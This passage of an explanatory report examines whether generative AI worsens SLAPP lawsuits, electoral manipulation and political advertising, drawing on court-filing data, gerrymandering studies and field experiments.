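The letter stops the freelancer, mainly because of the cost of defending a lawsuit, but it doesn't stop the newspaper. Even if she could prove every word and were certain to win, her expected cost would fall only to 60,000 euros, three times what the story is worth to her.

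The rule probably understates her difficulty. A newspaper can absorb a bill of 120,000 euros, but the same bill could ruin her, so she has reason to avoid even a small chance of it. The rule also leaves out the town's residents, who would benefit from learning about the bribe but would pay none of the legal costs. A story can therefore go unpublished even when it is worth far more to the public than the lawsuit would cost.

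Small outlets can pool some of this risk. Granger (2026), in *We can't have a lightning strike kill our business*, reports that The European Correspondent, a Europe-wide newsroom, raised 7,000 euros from its readers for three years of protection against such suits.

### How many SLAPPs there are

SafeJournalists' *2025 Report* cites CASE's count of 1,303 SLAPPs in 43 countries since 2010, including 167 filed in 2024. Blueprint for Free Speech's *CASE Report 2025* reports that companies and businesspeople brought 45.2 per cent of the cases from 2023, and politicians and public officials another 35.5 per cent. Corruption was the most common subject, at 36.1 per cent.

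CASE finds its cases through snowball sampling. Member organisations report suits in their own countries, journalists and lawyers point to others, and some defendants get in touch. Researchers check each case against a list of typical features, such as a disproportionate claim, and leave out those they cannot verify. The count therefore depends on who is looking for cases and who is willing to talk about them. It also changes as older cases come to light. The total rose by 254 between the 2024 and 2025 reports, but only 167 of the added cases were suits from 2024.

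CASE counts only suits that reached a court, so its figures exclude threat letters, which it believes do most of the silencing. Some defendants also don't report suits, either because they fear retaliation or because they face too many to have time to document them. The Croatian Journalists' Association reported at least 696 active suits against journalists and media in Croatia alone, with claims totalling more than 3.1 million euros. Not all of these were necessarily SLAPPs, but the average claim was only about 4,500 euros, and defending a suit could easily cost more than that.

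The count may also include suits that were not meant to silence critics, because observers can only infer why someone sued. CASE itself calls the classification a value judgement. In *'Process is the punishment'*, Ahmed (2025) mentions the pipeline company Energy Transfer's 300-million-dollar suit against Greenpeace among the American cases that critics had labelled SLAPPs. A month later, a North Dakota jury found for the company and awarded it more than 660 million dollars, which the judge later cut by about half. Greenpeace still regards the case as an attempt to silence it.

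A free speech group at New York University launched the first American database in November 2025. It has 500 cases from 2024, all of them cases in which a judge cited an anti-SLAPP law, so it misses the twelve states without such a law. Sixty-nine of the cases involved the media, and judges dismissed 46 of those at least in part. The European and American totals are not comparable, because the European total depends on reports from campaigners and the American total on the wording of judges' decisions.

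### Rules against SLAPPs

The European Union's Directive 2024/1069, adopted in April 2024, mainly addresses the cost of defence. It allows judges to dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early and to make abusive claimants pay the defendant's costs and a penalty. Suppose early dismissal, in the invented example, cut the cost of a defence to 20,000 euros and removed any chance of damages. After the letter, the freelance would expect to lose only 10,000 euros, so she would publish.

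The directive covers only civil and commercial cases with a cross-border element. About 110 of the SLAPPs that CASE documented between 2010 and 2024, or 8.5 per cent, meet the narrowest definition of cross-border, in which the two parties or the court are in different countries. The directive's definition is broader, because a dispute between two people in one country can qualify if some other relevant element lies abroad. A German advice centre found a cross-border element in 11 of about 40 possible SLAPPs it had handled. But CASE warns that courts may not apply the broader definition consistently, so the share of protected cases may not rise much.

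Member states had until May 2026 to write the directive into national law. In December 2025, CASE's monitors already expected most of them to miss the deadline, and Austria did. Its parliament had still not passed a bill when press freedom groups wrote an open letter on 30 November 2026, reproduced in *Austria* (Komarova, 2026). The groups welcomed the government's decision to cover domestic suits as well, but asked for tougher penalties and for protection in criminal cases, which the directive leaves out. Several European countries can still imprison people for defamation.

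The directive does not apply to Britain. The International Bar Association's *Freedom of expression* reports that members of parliament there introduced two bills of their own in June 2026. In the United States, 38 states and the District of Columbia offer varying protection, but there is no federal law.

Claimants can also bring a kind of case that the rules were not designed for. CASE has found that claimants increasingly use data protection and intellectual property law, where the usual defences for journalism may not apply. In EUalive's *Europe's anti-SLAPP law meets a lawsuit in disguise*, Antoinette Nikolova, director of the Balkan Free Media Initiative, describes a suit in Brussels that seeks to dissolve a media watchdog under ordinary company law.

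### Suits by a president, and courts under government control

Donald Trump sued news organisations long before he returned to the presidency in 2025, and he has continued in office. In October 2025 he refiled a $15 billion defamation suit against the *New York Times*, and a month later he threatened to sue the BBC for $1 billion. The BBC had apologised for how it edited one of his speeches, so a huge claim does not prove that the complaint is baseless.

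By the end of 2025, Donald Trump's lawsuits against news organisations had produced mixed results. ABC News agreed in December 2024 to pay 15 million dollars towards his presidential library, and Paramount, the owner of CBS, settled for 16 million in July 2025. Courts rejected his 475-million-dollar suit against CNN. After an earlier suit against the *New York Times* failed, a New York judge ordered him to pay nearly 400,000 dollars of the newspaper's and its reporters' legal costs.

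ABC and Paramount could easily have paid for a defence, so legal fees alone do not explain why they settled. When Paramount settled, it was waiting for federal regulators to approve a merger, which they did later that month. A company in this position has to consider what the government could do to its other business, as well as what the court might decide. Cheaper legal drafting has little effect on that pressure.

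Still, the judges who heard Trump's suits could rule against him and sometimes did. Where a government controls the courts, a rich newspaper may be no safer than a freelance journalist. Either is almost certain to lose, and the penalty may be prison or, as in Peru, the loss of a television channel. CASE therefore excludes criminal and administrative cases started by governments, but includes suits that officials bring as private individuals.

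People may not be able to speak freely even in a country with few SLAPPs. CASE recorded 26 new SLAPPs in Italy in 2023 and only ten in Turkey, where the state has prosecuted many journalists. Governments can also make private complaints more dangerous for critics by making defamation a crime. Republika Srpska, the mainly Serb part of Bosnia and Herzegovina, reintroduced criminal defamation in July 2023. By the following March, complainants had brought more than 50 criminal charges, some of them against journalists.

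### AI-assisted lawsuits by people without lawyers

Generative AI can draft a complaint or a threatening letter in minutes, which may lead more people to go to court without a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share of cases involving people who represented themselves was about 11 per cent for nearly two decades, then rose to 16.8 per cent in fiscal year 2025.

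| Fiscal year | Cases with a self-represented party |
|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (average) | 23,210 |
| 2023 | 27,370 |
| 2024 | 31,478 |
| 2025 | 41,490 |

eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) gives a newer figure from the same researchers, 29,323 cases in 2026 up to May. Almost all the growth came from people bringing suits. Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 19,705 cases a year between 2015 and 2022 and 39,167 in 2025, while cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896.

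AI is a likely cause of the increase in filings, but these figures cannot prove it because everyone gained access to chatbots at about the same time, leaving no comparison group. Shah and Levy therefore do not claim to have measured AI's effect. The pattern is consistent with AI being a cause. The increase was largest in types of case that depend mainly on writing a clear account of the facts, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and almost absent from patent and securities cases. In all but six states, filings in 2025 exceeded the highest number in any year before chatbots.

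Signs of AI use in the complaints support the same conclusion. Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI detector on 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, but 18 per cent of those from early 2026. Their sample included complaints by lawyers, whereas Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined only complaints by people without lawyers. He looked for signs such as even sentence length and words common in chatbot output. After allowing for older complaints that had the same features, he classified 13.9 per cent of the recent free-form complaints as AI-assisted.

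These percentages are rough, because legal language is repetitive and can confuse detectors. Detectors also wrongly flag non-native English speakers' writing more often than other people's and miss much paraphrased AI text, according to Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10 to 98 per cent of the same Californian complaints, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers calibrated their own method on filings with invented citations, because they could be confident that these involved AI. They found signs of AI in more than a third of the complaints they examined from Santa Clara County in 2026, compared with almost none in 2022. That figure leaves out debt collection cases, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for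 People Without Lawyers*.

Similar growth elsewhere may have other causes. EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) reports that Australia's Federal Court assigned 861 cases involving self-represented litigants to judges in the year to mid-2026, up from 477 a year earlier. The court did not attribute the increase to AI.

### The burden on courts and public bodies

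Each filing, order and hearing adds an entry to a case's record. Shah and Levy counted the entries made in the first six months of self-represented cases. In the second quarter of 2025, the average federal court in their data had 158 per cent more of these entries than before AI. Much of the increase came from a rise in the number of cases, but entries per case also rose, from 16.9 to 23.3. About the same share of cases ended within six months as before the pandemic, so the courts had not slowed down. Judges may be working harder, but the figures do not show that other people are waiting longer.

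A cheap way to file lawsuits spread quickly in Vermont. The federal court there received about 45 self-represented cases a year before 2022 and 1,121 in the fiscal year 2024. Nearly all the new cases came from immigrants asking the court to order the immigration service to decide their delayed applications. Online groups had recommended Vermont's small, fast court and shared instructions. In one guide, the writer described using Microsoft Copilot to write the petition and then paying a freelance lawyer 150 dollars to check it.

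These applicants had real grievances, and many could not have afforded a normal lawsuit. A surge in such cases can serve justice while also straining a public body. Shah and Levy point out that AI reduces the cost of suing an agency but not necessarily the agency's cost of responding, so unanswered cases may accumulate.

Chatbots sometimes cite court decisions that do not exist, which adds to the burden because the other side's lawyer has to search for them. OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) reports that the researcher Damien Charlotin had counted more than 1,200 cases of AI errors worldwide by April 2026, about 800 of them in the United States. Lawyers make these mistakes too, and a federal court ordered one in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. In *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, Lee (2026) reports that lawyers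 for American mortgage companies say recent suits by people without lawyers are full of fabricated citations and arguments that courts have already rejected.

### Does cheaper filing mean more silenced critics?

Companies, businesspeople, politicians and officials filed about four-fifths of the SLAPPs that CASE recorded in 2023. Almost all of them would have had a lawyer anyway. If a critic's report threatens a contract worth millions, saving 5,000 euros on drafting will hardly affect the decision to sue. For these claimants, AI mostly replaces drafting that a lawyer would have done, so the critic receives the same letter and faces the same legal bill.

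The greater danger comes from people who previously could not afford to sue, such as a restaurant owner angry about a review or a local politician with a grudge against a blogger. In a US federal court, they can write a complaint with a chatbot and file it for $405. The blogger may still need a lawyer, and the claimant's use of a chatbot does not reduce that lawyer's fees. Many small claimants could therefore silence people whom no wealthy claimant would have bothered to sue.

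So far there is little sign that the new lawsuits are mainly attempts to silence critics. They are most common in fields where the usual opponents are employers, lenders and public agencies. A change might show up in the federal category that includes libel, slander and assault. People without lawyers were already involved in 44.8 per cent of those cases between 2015 and 2022, so suing for libel without a lawyer is not new. Shah and Levy listed this category among the types of case where they expected AI to help most, but they give no separate figure for it after 2022. Federal cases are also limited evidence about state courts, which handle more than 90 per cent of American civil litigation.

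CASE's figures do not suggest a surge either. It initially reported 161 SLAPPs for 2022, 166 for 2023 and 167 for 2024, while self-represented filings in US federal courts rose by 15 per cent between 2023 and 2024. This is weak evidence, because CASE screened its cases more strictly from the 2024 report onwards and its volunteers and campaigners may miss small claims against little-known people.

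AI-assisted suits may also be cheaper to defeat than other suits. Cohen-Sasson studied civil rights cases and a mix of claims under other federal laws, counting only those that had ended. Courts dismissed 61.1 per cent of the cases with AI-flagged complaints, compared with 53.6 per cent of the others. About 48 per cent of the flagged cases ended before the defendant had filed an answer, compared with 39 per cent of the others. This would spare many defendants the most expensive stages, such as exchanging evidence and going to trial. But defendants often pay a lawyer to ask for a dismissal before they file an answer, so cases that end early are not always cheap. Unfinished cases may turn out differently.

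AI could add the most harm through threat letters, since sending one requires no filing fee and leaves no public record. If a claimant can send 500 letters for the former price of one, they could get many articles and reviews removed even if only a small share of the letters succeed. However, a letter from an expensive law firm frightens people partly because it shows that the sender is prepared to spend money. A letter that anyone could produce for free doesn't show this, and experienced editors may learn to ignore it, though someone who has never received a legal threat may not know the difference.

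No documented SLAPP campaign appears to have depended on generative AI. CASE's main findings for 2025 do not mention the technology, and the best-known political suits came from people who could easily afford lawyers. But a campaign of only threatening letters could easily have escaped notice, because nobody systematically records threats or how their senders wrote them.

### What AI can do for defendants

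A blogger who receives a legal threat can ask a chatbot what it means, which deadlines apply and whether the law protects the article. This could help, because people who do not understand a threat may give in to an empty one. The number of self-represented defendants fell slightly, so the court figures do not show that AI has led more people to defend themselves. But those figures leave out anyone who used a chatbot to answer a letter and never went to court.

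AI can also check a claimant's citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested five models on 1,300 extracts from legal documents containing inserted errors. GPT-5, a model from 2025, found 84.4 per cent of the errors when it could search for sources. Its overall score, which also accounts for false alarms, was only 55 per cent, which implies that more than half of its warnings were wrong. Newer models may do better, but defendants without subscriptions to commercial legal databases would still have trouble confirming the results.

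Companies can spread the cost of responding over many cases. Law360's *First Steps For Companies Facing AI-Assisted Pro Se Suits*, by lawyers at the firm Stradley Ronon, advises them to assess every such claim early and in the same way. A freelancer who faces one lawsuit cannot save money this way. Lawyers on both sides may also use AI to write more. In cases where the parties had lawyers, Shah and Levy found 23 per cent more docket entries in the first six months than before AI, and the other side may have to pay a lawyer to read each additional document.

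In the example of the bribed official, AI would have to cut the cost of a defence by more than five-sixths, to below 20,000 euros, before the freelance could publish. If it halved the cost to 60,000 euros, her expected loss after the letter would still be 40,000 euros, twice what the story is worth to her. A judge could cut the cost that far by dismissing the case early, but a chatbot probably could not while she still needed a lawyer to represent her in court.

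## How much do electoral rules decide, and where does generative AI touch them?

Electoral rules determine how much each vote counts. In most American elections the leading candidate takes a district's only seat, whereas many European countries allocate some or all seats in proportion to the vote. Other rules affect who votes at all. Citizens may have to register in advance or show identification. Officials remove people from the voter list when they die or move, and sometimes remove the wrong people. Closing a polling place lengthens the journey and the queue for everyone who used it.

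### Seven seats from half the vote

Suppose a country has ten districts with equal numbers of voters, and the governing party has drawn the boundaries. It gets 56 per cent of the vote in seven districts and 36 per cent in the other three. Its national share is (7 × 56 + 3 × 36) ÷ 10 = 50 per cent, but it wins seven of the ten seats. The opposition wins three districts with many more votes than it needs and loses the other seven.

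Now suppose a persuasion campaign moves half a percentage point of the vote in every district from the governing party to the opposition. The margin changes by a full point, because each voter who switches takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. In the seven governing-party districts, the party's lead falls from 12 points to 11, and no seat changes hands. A shift of that size can decide only seats with a margin of less than one point.

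In a bad year, the same map works against the party that drew it. If the opposition gains slightly more than 6 points everywhere, it wins all seven of those districts and holds every seat in the country. Americans call a map that fails this way a dummymander. A party that wants extra seats has to spread its supporters more thinly across districts, so it has to accept more risk.

Real districts vary more than these ten, so even a small shift in opinion usually moves some seats. Kenny, McCartan and colleagues estimated in *Widespread Partisan Gerrymandering Mostly Cancels Nationally, but Reduces Electoral Competition* (2022) that, on the maps drawn after the 2020 census, an extra percentage point of the national vote would win a party 7.8 more of the 435 US House seats. At that rate, half a point would win about four seats.

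### How researchers measure a gerrymander

A party can win half the votes and fewer than half the seats without anyone cheating. Democrats live close together in cities, so even a neutral mapmaker tends to give them a few districts that they win by very large margins. To separate the effect of geography from that of gerrymandering (drawing boundaries for a party's advantage), researchers use a computer to generate thousands of maps under the state's legal rules, without regard to party, and compare the real map with them.

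Kenny and colleagues did this for the whole country and found that gerrymandering gave Republicans 8.6 extra seats in some states and Democrats 6.2 in others. The net Republican gain was about two seats, fewer than a half-point gain in the national vote would bring. In *Gerrymandering and geographic polarization have reduced electoral competition*, Jasny, Simko and colleagues (2025) found that where voters live gave Republicans a larger advantage, nearly ten seats in a tied national election.

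Even when the two parties' gerrymanders cancel out nationally, a Democrat in a gerrymandered Texas district gains no local representation from a gerrymander in Illinois. Both parties' maps also protect incumbents. The real maps had 34 highly competitive districts, compared with 50 on the neutral ones. Kenny and colleagues found that a one-point national shift would have moved 7.8 seats on the real maps, compared with 9.2 on the neutral ones. Gerrymandering had therefore made the House less responsive to any change of opinion, whether a good argument or a forged photograph caused it.

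### The redrawn maps of 2025 and 2026

American states usually redraw their House districts once a decade. In 2025 President Trump urged Republican-led states to do it early, and Texas produced a map designed to gain Republicans five seats. Bisognano (2026), who heads the Democratic Party's redistricting organisation, counts eight Republican states whose new maps targeted up to 16 seats in total, in *Election Shows that Democrats Destroyed Trump’s Gerrymandering Scheme*. Cameron (2026), in *Why Republican redistricting flopped*, notes that Ohio, one of the eight, was required by its constitution to draw a new map. Democrats replied with a map targeting five seats in California, and a court case in Utah produced one more Democratic-leaning district.

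Courts decided which of these maps voters would use. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2019 that federal judges cannot settle disputes over partisan gerrymandering, so opponents of a map had to rely on state law or show racial discrimination. *How Election Rules Affect Who Wins* (Grimmer and Hersh, 2024) quotes a North Carolina legislator in the 2019 case who had openly explained his motive: "I think electing Republicans is better than electing Democrats." In December 2025, the Supreme Court let Texas use its map although a lower court had found that it was probably a racial gerrymander, according to Michigan Public's *After Texas ruling, Trump and Republicans head to 2026* (2025). Two months later it also allowed California's map, PBS's *A state by state guide to the redistricting fight* reports. In Virginia, voters approved a map that could have brought Democrats four seats, but the Miami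 Herald reports that the state's highest court threw out the referendum because legislators had not followed proper procedure.

The largest legal change came on 29 April 2026, when the Supreme Court decided *Louisiana v. Callais* by 6 to 3. Louisiana had created a second majority-Black district, relying on the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which protects minority voters. The Court held that the act had not required this district, so the state's use of race was unconstitutional, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) explains. According to NPR's *Supreme Court calls Louisiana's House map an 'unconstitutional racial gerrymander'* (2026), the decision formally kept the relevant part of the act but left it with almost no force. Alabama, Louisiana and Tennessee then drew new maps.

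In June, Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026) estimated the combined effect of the redraws. Democrats needed to improve on their 2024 national margin by 3.1 points to win the House before the redraws, and by nearly 5 afterwards. To make up the difference, nearly 1 per cent of voters would have to switch to them. That is roughly five times the national effect that DellaVigna and Kaplan found for Fox News in 2000.

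In November the Democrats did far better than that, winning at least 257 seats, their most since 2008, according to *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?* (Rakich, 2026). Republicans won only two of the 15 seats they had targeted on the maps in use.

| State | Seats Republicans targeted | Targeted seats they won |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 5 | 1 |
| Florida | 4 | 0 |
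| Ohio | 2 | 0 |
| Alabama | 1 | 0 |
| North Carolina | 1 | 0 |
| Tennessee | 1 | 1 |
| Louisiana | 1 | Runoff |
| Missouri | 1 | Courts blocked the map |

Many commentators concluded that the plan had backfired. Political Wire's *What the GOP Gerrymandering Backfire Means for 2028* (2026) quotes CNN's Aaron Blake, who wrote that the plan cost Republicans seats overall. He attributed this mainly to the North Carolina map, which spread Republican voters too thinly and let Democrats capture at least six Republican districts. But this compares the result with the seats Republicans held before the election, when the right comparison is with the seats they would have won in 2026 on the old maps.

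In *Did Re-Redistricting Actually Hurt Republicans?*, Trende (2026) roughly estimated that baseline. For each of several states, he measured how far the margin in each district had moved since the 2024 presidential election and applied the median shift to the old districts. In North Carolina, that shift was 17.4 points towards the Democrats, enough to give them ten of the state's 14 seats on either map. In Texas, the two Republican incumbents who lost would probably have lost on the old map too. Florida's new map may have saved two Republican seats. In California, Republicans looked set to lose five of their nine seats on the new map, but they would have lost four or five on the old one.

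Trende stresses that this is a heuristic. Candidates might have made different choices on the old maps, and anger over *Callais* may have brought more Black voters to the polls. But two other analyses reached similar conclusions. Rakich estimated that Republicans won several more seats than they would have on the 2024 maps. A *New York Times* analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *Redistricting Wars Didn’t Really Backfire on Republicans* (2026), found that redistricting backfired only in North Carolina, and only slightly.

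The *Times* also used a baseline with no gerrymandering. On neutral maps, Democrats might have won nearly 20 more districts in Texas, Florida and Georgia alone. This is far more than "several" because the old maps already favoured Republicans.

A party can lose on a map drawn to favour it. Ohio's new map appeared designed to elect ten Republicans and five Democrats, but seven Republicans and eight Democrats won. *Quantifying Gerrymandering in Ohio* (Herschlag, Mattingly and Zhou, 2026) compared it with computer-drawn maps that were equally compact and kept counties and towns together to a similar degree. The official map favoured Republicans unusually strongly, but a large swing to the Democrats overcame that advantage. In a close year, a few seats could have decided who controlled the House, since Democrats went into the election needing to gain only three.

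### Restrictions on voting

Laws that make voting harder cause as much anger as gerrymandering, but they usually move far fewer votes. Grimmer and Hersh explain why with a calculation that amounts to this:

net votes shifted = eligible voters × share affected × change in turnout × gap in party support

They imagine a state with a million eligible voters and a new requirement that affects 4 per cent of them. Turnout in this group falls by 3 percentage points, and the group favours Democrats by 60 to 40. The law stops 1,200 people from voting, 720 Democrats and 480 Republicans, so Republicans gain a net 240 votes. If Republicans had lost the last election by 51 to 49 per cent, they would lose again by almost the same margin.

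Research on real laws has found effects of about this size. *Strict ID Laws Don't Stop Voters* (Cantoni and Pons, 2021) used 1.6 billion observations of American voters from 2008 to 2018 to compare states that introduced strict identification requirements with states that did not. The laws lowered turnout by an estimated 0.1 percentage points. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 2.8, so a loss large enough to matter in a close race remains possible. The study also found no sign that the laws reduced fraud.

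The effect may be small because parties work harder to bring the affected voters to the polls. Cantoni and Pons found that campaigns became 4.7 percentage points more likely to contact non-white voters after these laws, which may have hidden a modest effect. Grimmer and Hersh reviewed the research on these efforts and do not think they can explain the general pattern. The studies they cite also found small effects for other rules. Long queues reduce turnout by about 1 percentage point, and posting a ballot to every voter raises it by about 2.

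A rule can have larger effects when it keeps out a large group that mostly supports one side, as literacy tests and other barriers did in the American South. In Mississippi, only about 7 per cent of Black adults were registered before the Voting Rights Act, compared with about 60 per cent two years after it passed. The findings on identification laws therefore cover only the restrictions that American states adopt today, under legal limits that courts can loosen. They also measure only turnout and party advantage, which leaves out the harm to individual voters, such as the 480 Republicans in the invented example who lost their vote even though their party gained from the law.

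### Hungary's formula helps, then removes, a government

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, rewrote Hungary's electoral law in 2011, after it had won a two-thirds majority. Voters now fill 106 of the 199 seats in single-member districts and 93 from party lists. Countries with mixed systems often use the list seats to compensate parties that lose in the districts. Hungary's formula does some of this by adding losing candidates' votes to their parties' lists, but it also gives winning parties extra list votes. If a candidate wins a district by 25,000 votes to 15,000, the winner's party gets the seat and another 9,999 votes on its list, the number it did not need to win.

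In 2014 Fidesz won 45 per cent of the list vote and 133 seats, exactly the number needed for the two-thirds majority that can change the constitution. It won two-thirds again in 2018 and 2022, with about half the vote each time. In 2024 it used its majority to cut the number of districts in Budapest, where the opposition was strong, from 18 to 16.

The formula favours whichever party is largest, and in April 2026 that was Péter Magyar's Tisza party rather than Fidesz. Most opposition voters united behind Tisza, which won just over half of the list vote and more than two-thirds of the seats. Orbán's own rules had protected him well while his opponents were divided, but when he lost office, the bonus that had enlarged his majorities went to Tisza.

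The rules can still do harm. For years they gave Fidesz the power to change the constitution with the support of about half the voters. The result also doesn't isolate the rules' effect, because most of the country's media also supported the government.

### Maps and lists before generative AI

Computers have shaped electoral rules for decades, so stories about "AI" in this field often concern older software. Jasny and colleagues report that Republicans were already using sophisticated mapping technology for the 2010 redistricting. Without generative AI, such programs can add up populations and past votes as the user moves a boundary, and others can search millions of possible boundaries automatically.

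A chatbot could help someone write a mapping program or a speech defending the result, but the parties already employ people who do both. The hard part in 2025 and 2026, including for Virginia's Democrats, was getting maps through legislatures, referendums and courts. Generative AI probably adds close to no harm here, and nobody appears to have traced a single seat to it. Better software also helps critics. Members of the public submitted 104 maps to the Ohio commission, and Herschlag and colleagues found that the typical one was roughly in line with their own neutral maps.

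Matching names on voter lists is also an old use of computers, and it can go badly wrong without AI. Suppose two states each have 500 voters called John Smith, with birth dates spread evenly over 50 years. There are 250,000 possible pairs with one man from each state, and about 18,000 possible birth dates, so about 14 pairs will share a birth date by chance. A careless official would conclude that 14 men had registered twice. A system called Interstate Crosscheck compared American voter lists by full name and date of birth. Goel, Meredith and colleagues calculated in 2020 that one of its suggested methods for removing duplicates would have deleted about 300 registrations used to cast apparently legitimate votes for each one used to cast a double vote.

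### Mass challenges to registrations

In some states, private citizens can ask officials to remove other people from the voter list. Georgia confirmed in 2021 that one voter may challenge an unlimited number of others in the same county. By 2023, ProPublica had counted nearly 100,000 challenges there, about 89,000 of them from six people. These activists worked mainly with spreadsheets and public records, and officials rejected most of their challenges. A later program, EagleAI, made the work easier by comparing voter lists with other records and helping users prepare the forms. Despite its name, it mainly matches databases, according to published descriptions.

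Mass challenges are therefore well documented, but a large added effect from generative AI is still only a fear. It could plausibly come from using language models to process messy evidence. A model can read thousands of obituaries, property records and social media pages and write a separate, convincing explanation for each challenge. This would let people without technical skills do what the six Georgians did, and officials could no longer reject a whole batch of forms for having identical wording.

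In a hypothetical state with a million voters, activists use a chatbot to challenge 10,000 people's voter registrations, and officials wrongly remove 1,000 of them. Half of the people removed would have voted, and they favour one party by 60 to 40. That party loses a net 100 votes, which would matter only in an extremely close election. But if each challenge takes a clerk 15 minutes, county offices spend 2,500 hours on them, more than a year of one person's full-time work. As with AI-assisted lawsuits, AI reduces the sender's work but not the recipient's.

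Federal law limits the damage by banning systematic removals of voters from the rolls in the 90 days before a federal election, although states disagree about how far the ban covers individual challenges. People wrongly removed can often cast a provisional ballot, which counts if they prove their eligibility. Both safeguards depend on election staff having time to check.

### False instructions on how to vote

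Telling opponents the wrong date or method of voting is an old trick that needs little technology. During the 2016 American campaign, Douglass Mackey posted images inviting Hillary Clinton's supporters to vote by text message, which is impossible. People sent the text from at least 4,900 phone numbers. Nobody knows how many of them were joking or went on to vote properly, so the number of lost votes is unknown even in this well-documented case. A jury convicted Mackey in 2023, but an appeals court overturned the verdict two years later.

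Generative AI can imitate a local official's voice or translate a lie into ten languages, and the 2024 robocall that cloned Biden's voice shows that people will try. The message still has to reach voters who believe it and do not check. But unlike ordinary propaganda, a lie about how to vote does not need to change anyone's political views. A loyal supporter who would dismiss an attack on their candidate may accept a wrong closing time for the polls.

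Chatbots can also mislead voters without anyone intending it. In early 2024 a project that brought together American election officials and AI researchers put voters' questions to five leading models and judged about half of the answers inaccurate. One answer was that Californians could vote by text message, the same falsehood that Mackey had spread. The project tested the models through a programming interface rather than the products most people use, and today's models are far better, so the error rate it found is a poor guide to 2026. There is no good estimate of how many people received such answers or failed to vote because of them.

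### Harassment of election officials

In a 2024 survey by the Brennan Center, an American legal institute, 38 per cent of local election officials said they had experienced threats, harassment or abuse. Much of this began after the 2020 election, before chatbots were in general use. Two of the best-known victims, the Georgia election workers Ruby Freeman and Shaye Moss, received many threats after Donald Trump's allies misdescribed genuine security footage of them counting ballots. This kind of misleading material, called a cheap fake, can be produced without AI.

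A harasser can now use a model to write hundreds of differently worded messages or to imitate a colleague's voice. A campaign can also overwhelm a small office with plausible public records requests that the office must legally answer. Officials have reason to prepare for this, but how much of the abuse AI has added is unknown, because a survey of people who receive abuse cannot establish how the senders wrote it. Any increase would fall on people who are already deciding whether to stay in the job. When an experienced clerk leaves, the office loses someone who could catch a wrongful challenge or correct a false closing time.

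## What did political advertising and personal data achieve, and does generative AI improve on them?

An advertisement, unlike a redrawn district, works only if it affects how people vote or whether they vote. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* that digital advertising grew from 2 or 3 per cent of American political advertising spending in 2016 to 18 per cent, or 1.6 billion dollars, in 2020. The best experiments have found small effects or none, though campaigns evidently think digital advertising works.

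### What field experiments found

In a field experiment, a real campaign chooses at random which voters to contact, and researchers compare them with the voters it left alone. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined the results of 49 such experiments, nine of them their own. The average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Most of the evidence concerned letters, phone calls and visits. Kalla and Broockman's best guess for television and online advertising was also zero, but it was based on fewer studies.

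They think party labels explain much of this. By election day most voters know which party they prefer and have heard the main arguments, so they learn little from one more leaflet. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and ballot measures, where voters have no party label to follow. Campaigns also persuaded some voters many months before a general election, but the effect faded before the vote.

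Campaigns did better when they worked hard to find persuadable voters. Early in the 2016 campaign, the canvassing organisation Working America ran experiments to learn which kinds of people responded to its visits, then concentrated on those people. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and intuition, according to a Scholars Strategy Network summary (2017).

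Some practitioners objected that most experiments tested too little advertising. Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, tested much more. Acronym, a left-leaning organisation, spent $8.9 million over eight months on social media advertisements against Donald Trump in five closely contested states. The people it targeted saw an average of 754 advertisements each, while a randomly chosen group of about 288,000 similar voters saw none.

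The campaign had no detectable effect on overall turnout. It raised turnout by an estimated 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The difference between the two groups was barely statistically significant. Aggarwal and colleagues used official voting records, which show who voted but not for whom, so they could not tell whether anyone had switched candidates.

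Allcott and colleagues did the opposite and removed advertisements. For the six weeks before the 2020 election, Meta replaced all political advertisements with commercial ones for randomly chosen volunteers on Facebook and Instagram. Volunteers on Facebook who kept their normal feeds saw an average of 23 political advertisements a week. Removing political advertisements had no detectable effect on volunteers' knowledge, polarisation, turnout, donations or opinion of the candidates. Meta worked with the researchers but could not block publication.

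These results are more precise for opinions than for votes. The study counted a vote for Trump as 1 and a vote for Biden as −1, and its confidence intervals rule out an average change of more than 0.027 on that scale, or 2.7 percentage points of the margin between the candidates. It could therefore have missed an effect large enough to decide a close state. The experiment also covered only the end of a very polarised campaign, when most people had made up their minds. However, *Does Digital Advertising Affect Vote Choice* (Coppock, Green and Porter, 2022) also found very small effects in Florida's 2018 elections, which had no presidential race.

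### When a tiny effect is enough

Judging by the figures from Acronym's campaign, such an effect usually matters little. If half a million Biden leaners and half a million Trump leaners saw the advertisements, which is close to the real numbers, about 2,000 more Biden leaners and about 1,500 fewer Trump leaners would vote. If each group split 65 to 35 in favour of the candidate it leaned towards, Biden would gain a net 600 votes from the first group and 450 from the second, or 1,050 in total.

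Biden won Arizona, the closest of the five states, by 10,457 votes, so 1,050 votes spread over all five would not have changed the result in any of them. In Florida in 2000, where Bush won by 537 votes, the same number would have changed who became president. Campaigns can't know in advance which election will be that close, so they may be sensible to pay for effects that hardly ever matter. Online advertising is also cheap enough for a very small effect to repay its cost. Allcott and colleagues could rule out only returns above 30 net votes per 1,000 dollars, and an earlier estimate for television was six, so online advertising could still be better value than television.

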